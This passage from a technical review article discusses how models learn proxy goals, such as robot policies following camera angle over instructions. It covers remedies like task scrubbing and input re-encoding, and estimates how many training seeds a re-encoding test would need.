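Developers may be able to compare candidates without running a robot. Let h be a model's internal activity just before it outputs a movement in a swapped test. Let c_task be its average activity when it received the same instruction with the original angle, and c_cue its average activity when it saw the same angle with the original instruction. Gerigk and colleagues define the action margin as

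m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

The margin is −1 if the activity matches the instruction and +1 if it matches the angle. Across 21 combinations of model and camera angle, a higher margin generally went with a stronger tendency to follow the angle (a rank correlation of 0.83). The researchers also blocked the flow of information at individual layers. In the three models they analysed this way, images pushed the activity towards the wrong task in the early layers. The instruction corrected this in later layers of SmolVLA, but in models that followed the angle the correction was weak or reversed.

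### Task scrubbing

The same researchers also changed the training objective, using a method they call task scrubbing. During training, an added classifier tries to work out from the image features which task the robot is doing. The total loss is

L = L_action + w · L_task

where L_action measures errors in the robot's movements, L_task measures the classifier's errors and w sets the strength of the method. The classifier learns to reduce L_task. The gradient changes sign before it reaches the image-processing layers, so those layers learn to increase it. As a result, the image features that identify the task keep shifting, while the instruction stays the same and becomes the easier cue to learn from.

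The table shows results for the largest difference in camera angle, averaged over three seeds, before and after scrubbing:

| Model | Success, angles swapped | Followed the angle | Success, original angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% | 37% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
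| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

For π0.5, the method failed on one of the three seeds, which still followed the angle about 90% of the time. In a second simulator, where the misleading cue was background colour, scrubbing again increased success in the swapped tests. But two of the five models became much worse at the original combinations, falling from 95% to 50% and from 97% to 57%. On a real robot, the version of SmolVLA with the older vision-language model went from failing every swapped trial to succeeding in every one, though each condition had only one seed.

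Scrubbing leaves the cue in the image features, and simple classifiers trained afterwards could still identify the task from them. In this respect it resembles a re-encoding inside the network, which keeps the information but makes it harder to use during training. Penalizing the model for attending to the images, a cruder method, was less effective and left π0 following the angle 68% of the time.

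### Four points of comparison

| | Input encoding | Minimax regret | Different pretrained model | Task scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | Usually the misleading cue | Levels that separate the goals, with correct rewards | A conflict test for choosing a model | Task labels and a conflict test for tuning |
| Information lost | None with re-encoding, some with removal | None | Depends on the model | Apparently little |
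| After further training | Still acts if the encoding stays in place | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Extra cost | Low before training, high for a pretrained model | About twice the running time | One fine-tuning run per candidate | Little computing, but separate tuning for each model |

Minimax regret requires the least knowledge of the proxy goal, since the adversary searches for any level where the agent does badly. Task scrubbing can also train its classifier without specifying whether the camera angle or the background is the misleading cue, but tuning the method relied on that knowledge. The researchers chose w for each model partly by the model's success in the swapped tests, which someone who didn't know the cue could not have built, and the best values ranged from 0.175 to 12. They also tried only pairs of tasks, so it is unclear how scrubbing would work for a robot with hundreds.

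There is less evidence about further training. A permanent encoding, such as ASIDE's rotation of data tokens, also applies to every later example. The effect of a temporary change may not last. The shape bias from staged blur lasted to the end of training, but the benefit of Park and colleagues' uninformative textures did not.

Brown and Young model how early preferences persist through a second stage of training. In their model, each stage changes the values of the current goal's features just enough to bring their total up to a target. Suppose the target is 1, all features are equally easy to learn and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross gives red and cross 0.5 each. If the next goal is a red ring, its features already total 0.5, so red and ring gain only 0.25 each. The final values are 0.75 for red, 0.5 for cross and 0.25 for ring. The agent therefore prefers a blue cross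 to a blue ring, even though its most recent training rewarded only rings. An encoding that affects the first stage could therefore have a lasting effect. However, the order of training explained only a small part of the differences between their agents.

### When no training example separates the cues

The best argument for changing the encoding is that it can work even when the training data contain no evidence against the proxy goal. Zhao and colleagues' robot did better at new table heights without its position readings, although every demonstration of the pen task used the same height. The gap in position numbers helped language models even though the operator's instruction came first in every training example.

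When no training levels separated the intended goal from the proxy, regret training succeeded only if the adversary's edits could create some, for example by moving the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes a designer can train on separating levels once they have been found. That assumption fails if nobody can safely stage the situation or reliably score what the agent does in it. In those cases, an encoding can still make the intended cue easier to learn, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

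The main argument against changing the encoding is that the designer must already know which cue is wrong. A designer who knows this can often create examples that contradict that cue, which may work better, as Wang and colleagues' swapped messages did in some tests. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of shortcut research, notes that many other remedies also require prior knowledge of the shortcut.

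The objection is weaker for encodings based on a symmetry. Someone who shuffles the colour codes in grid puzzles has to know only that the codes are arbitrary, which is easier than predicting whether the model would have used their order, their parity or something else.

Large pretrained models raise a different problem, because their developers choose most of the encoding before training begins. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, converted a 27-billion-parameter language model to read single bytes instead of tokens, which took about 1,430 GPU-hours of training. The new model was better at tasks that depend on spelling and matched the original on several general tests, but it scored 4 to 6 points lower on others and wrote Chinese at about a quarter of the speed. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, converted a smaller model using less than 1% of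 a typical pretraining budget.

Converting a finished model to a new encoding might not remove its proxy goals. The first stage of the *Bolmo* procedure trains the new model to reproduce the old one's behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues relied partly on answers written by the original model. Both methods could pass on a preference that the old encoding had helped to create. Developers can introduce some encodings, such as position gaps and rotated embeddings, during fine-tuning without a full conversion, but they still start from a model that has already learned certain behaviours.

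### Is encoding underused?

No survey seems to have counted how often developers compare encodings to see which goal a model learns, so calling encoding changes an underused remedy is a judgement. Indirect evidence suggests that they get little attention. *Navigating Shortcuts* sorts remedies by whether they change the dataset, the model or its use after training, with no separate category for input encoding. An overview in *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) covers changes to data, training and objectives but doesn't mention encoding. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers the representations that agents learn, not the form in which observations arrive.

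Poor reporting makes practice hard to judge. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, notes that papers often don't specify their preprocessing. In the narrow field of predicting how software settings affect performance, *Deep Configuration Performance Learning* (2024) found that 56 of 99 studies gave too little attention to preprocessing.

Engineers compare encodings for performance. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (Wolgast and Nieße, 2025) calls reinforcement-learning environment design "an underexplored topic" and describes an automated search over 15 design choices for controlling power grids. Five of these determine whether the agent receives extra measurements that it could in principle calculate from the others. The search scores each design by its cost and its violations of grid limits, so it would not detect a proxy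 goal that did equally well on both.

Such comparisons don't always find an effect. *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices* (2025) describes 110 agents trained to inspect a spacecraft. Giving them a count of the points they had already inspected made them perform worse, but changing the reference frame for their measurements hardly affected performance. A developer can't assume that encoding will matter in a new task, so it is worth testing.

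### A re-encoding test

A developer could test whether encoding affects a model's goal by keeping the information fixed and changing only its form. For the yellow-line maze, the test might use four encodings:

- the usual red, green and blue channels;
- the same channels, with red divided by four;
- the average of red and green, half their difference, and blue;
- the usual channels plus a map of edges calculated from them.

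Each encoding keeps all the information in the original image unless the software rounds the values. The third puts yellow in a single channel, where red and green lines are equally bright, so it should reduce the accidental preference for one color over the other. The fourth makes shape easier to extract.

The developer would train agents from several seeds with each encoding, on the same levels, and check that every agent could still navigate. Each agent would then choose between the yellow gem and the red line, and between other pairs that separate colour from shape. If the choices differ more between encodings than between seeds, the encoding is affecting the goal. This would also be a sign that the training data don't determine the goal, even if the developer doesn't yet know which encoding is best.

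The number of seeds depends on the size of the effect. If about half the agents choose the gem, the standard error of the difference between two encodings with n seeds each is

√(0.5/n)

If two encodings each lead to a given proxy goal in about half of runs, the standard error of the difference between their rates is 16 percentage points with 20 seeds per encoding, so only a difference of about 30 points or more would be distinguishable from noise. With 100 seeds per encoding, the standard error falls to 7 points and the detectable difference to about 14. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small maze took 40 minutes per run, so four encodings with 100 seeds each would take about 267 GPU-hours.

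Rare behaviour needs many more runs. If a behaviour occurs in 1 run out of 500, the probability of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − 1/500)ⁿ

A behaviour that occurs in one run in 500 has about an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 100 runs, and a 64% chance in 512. Reaching 95% takes 1,497 runs. If 100 runs show no examples, the true rate could still be nearly 3%. Testing whether a new encoding has made such a rare behaviour rarer is harder still, because 512 runs with each encoding would produce only about one example to compare.

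Nobody can pretrain a large language model 100 times for a test like this. A developer could run the test with fine-tuning instead, but a pretrained model has already been trained on the usual encoding, so any new encoding starts at a disadvantage. Comparing several equally unfamiliar encodings, such as different random shuffles of the colour codes, would reduce this problem. For robot models, the action margin could replace many of the trials, since it needs only the first camera image of each recorded demonstration.
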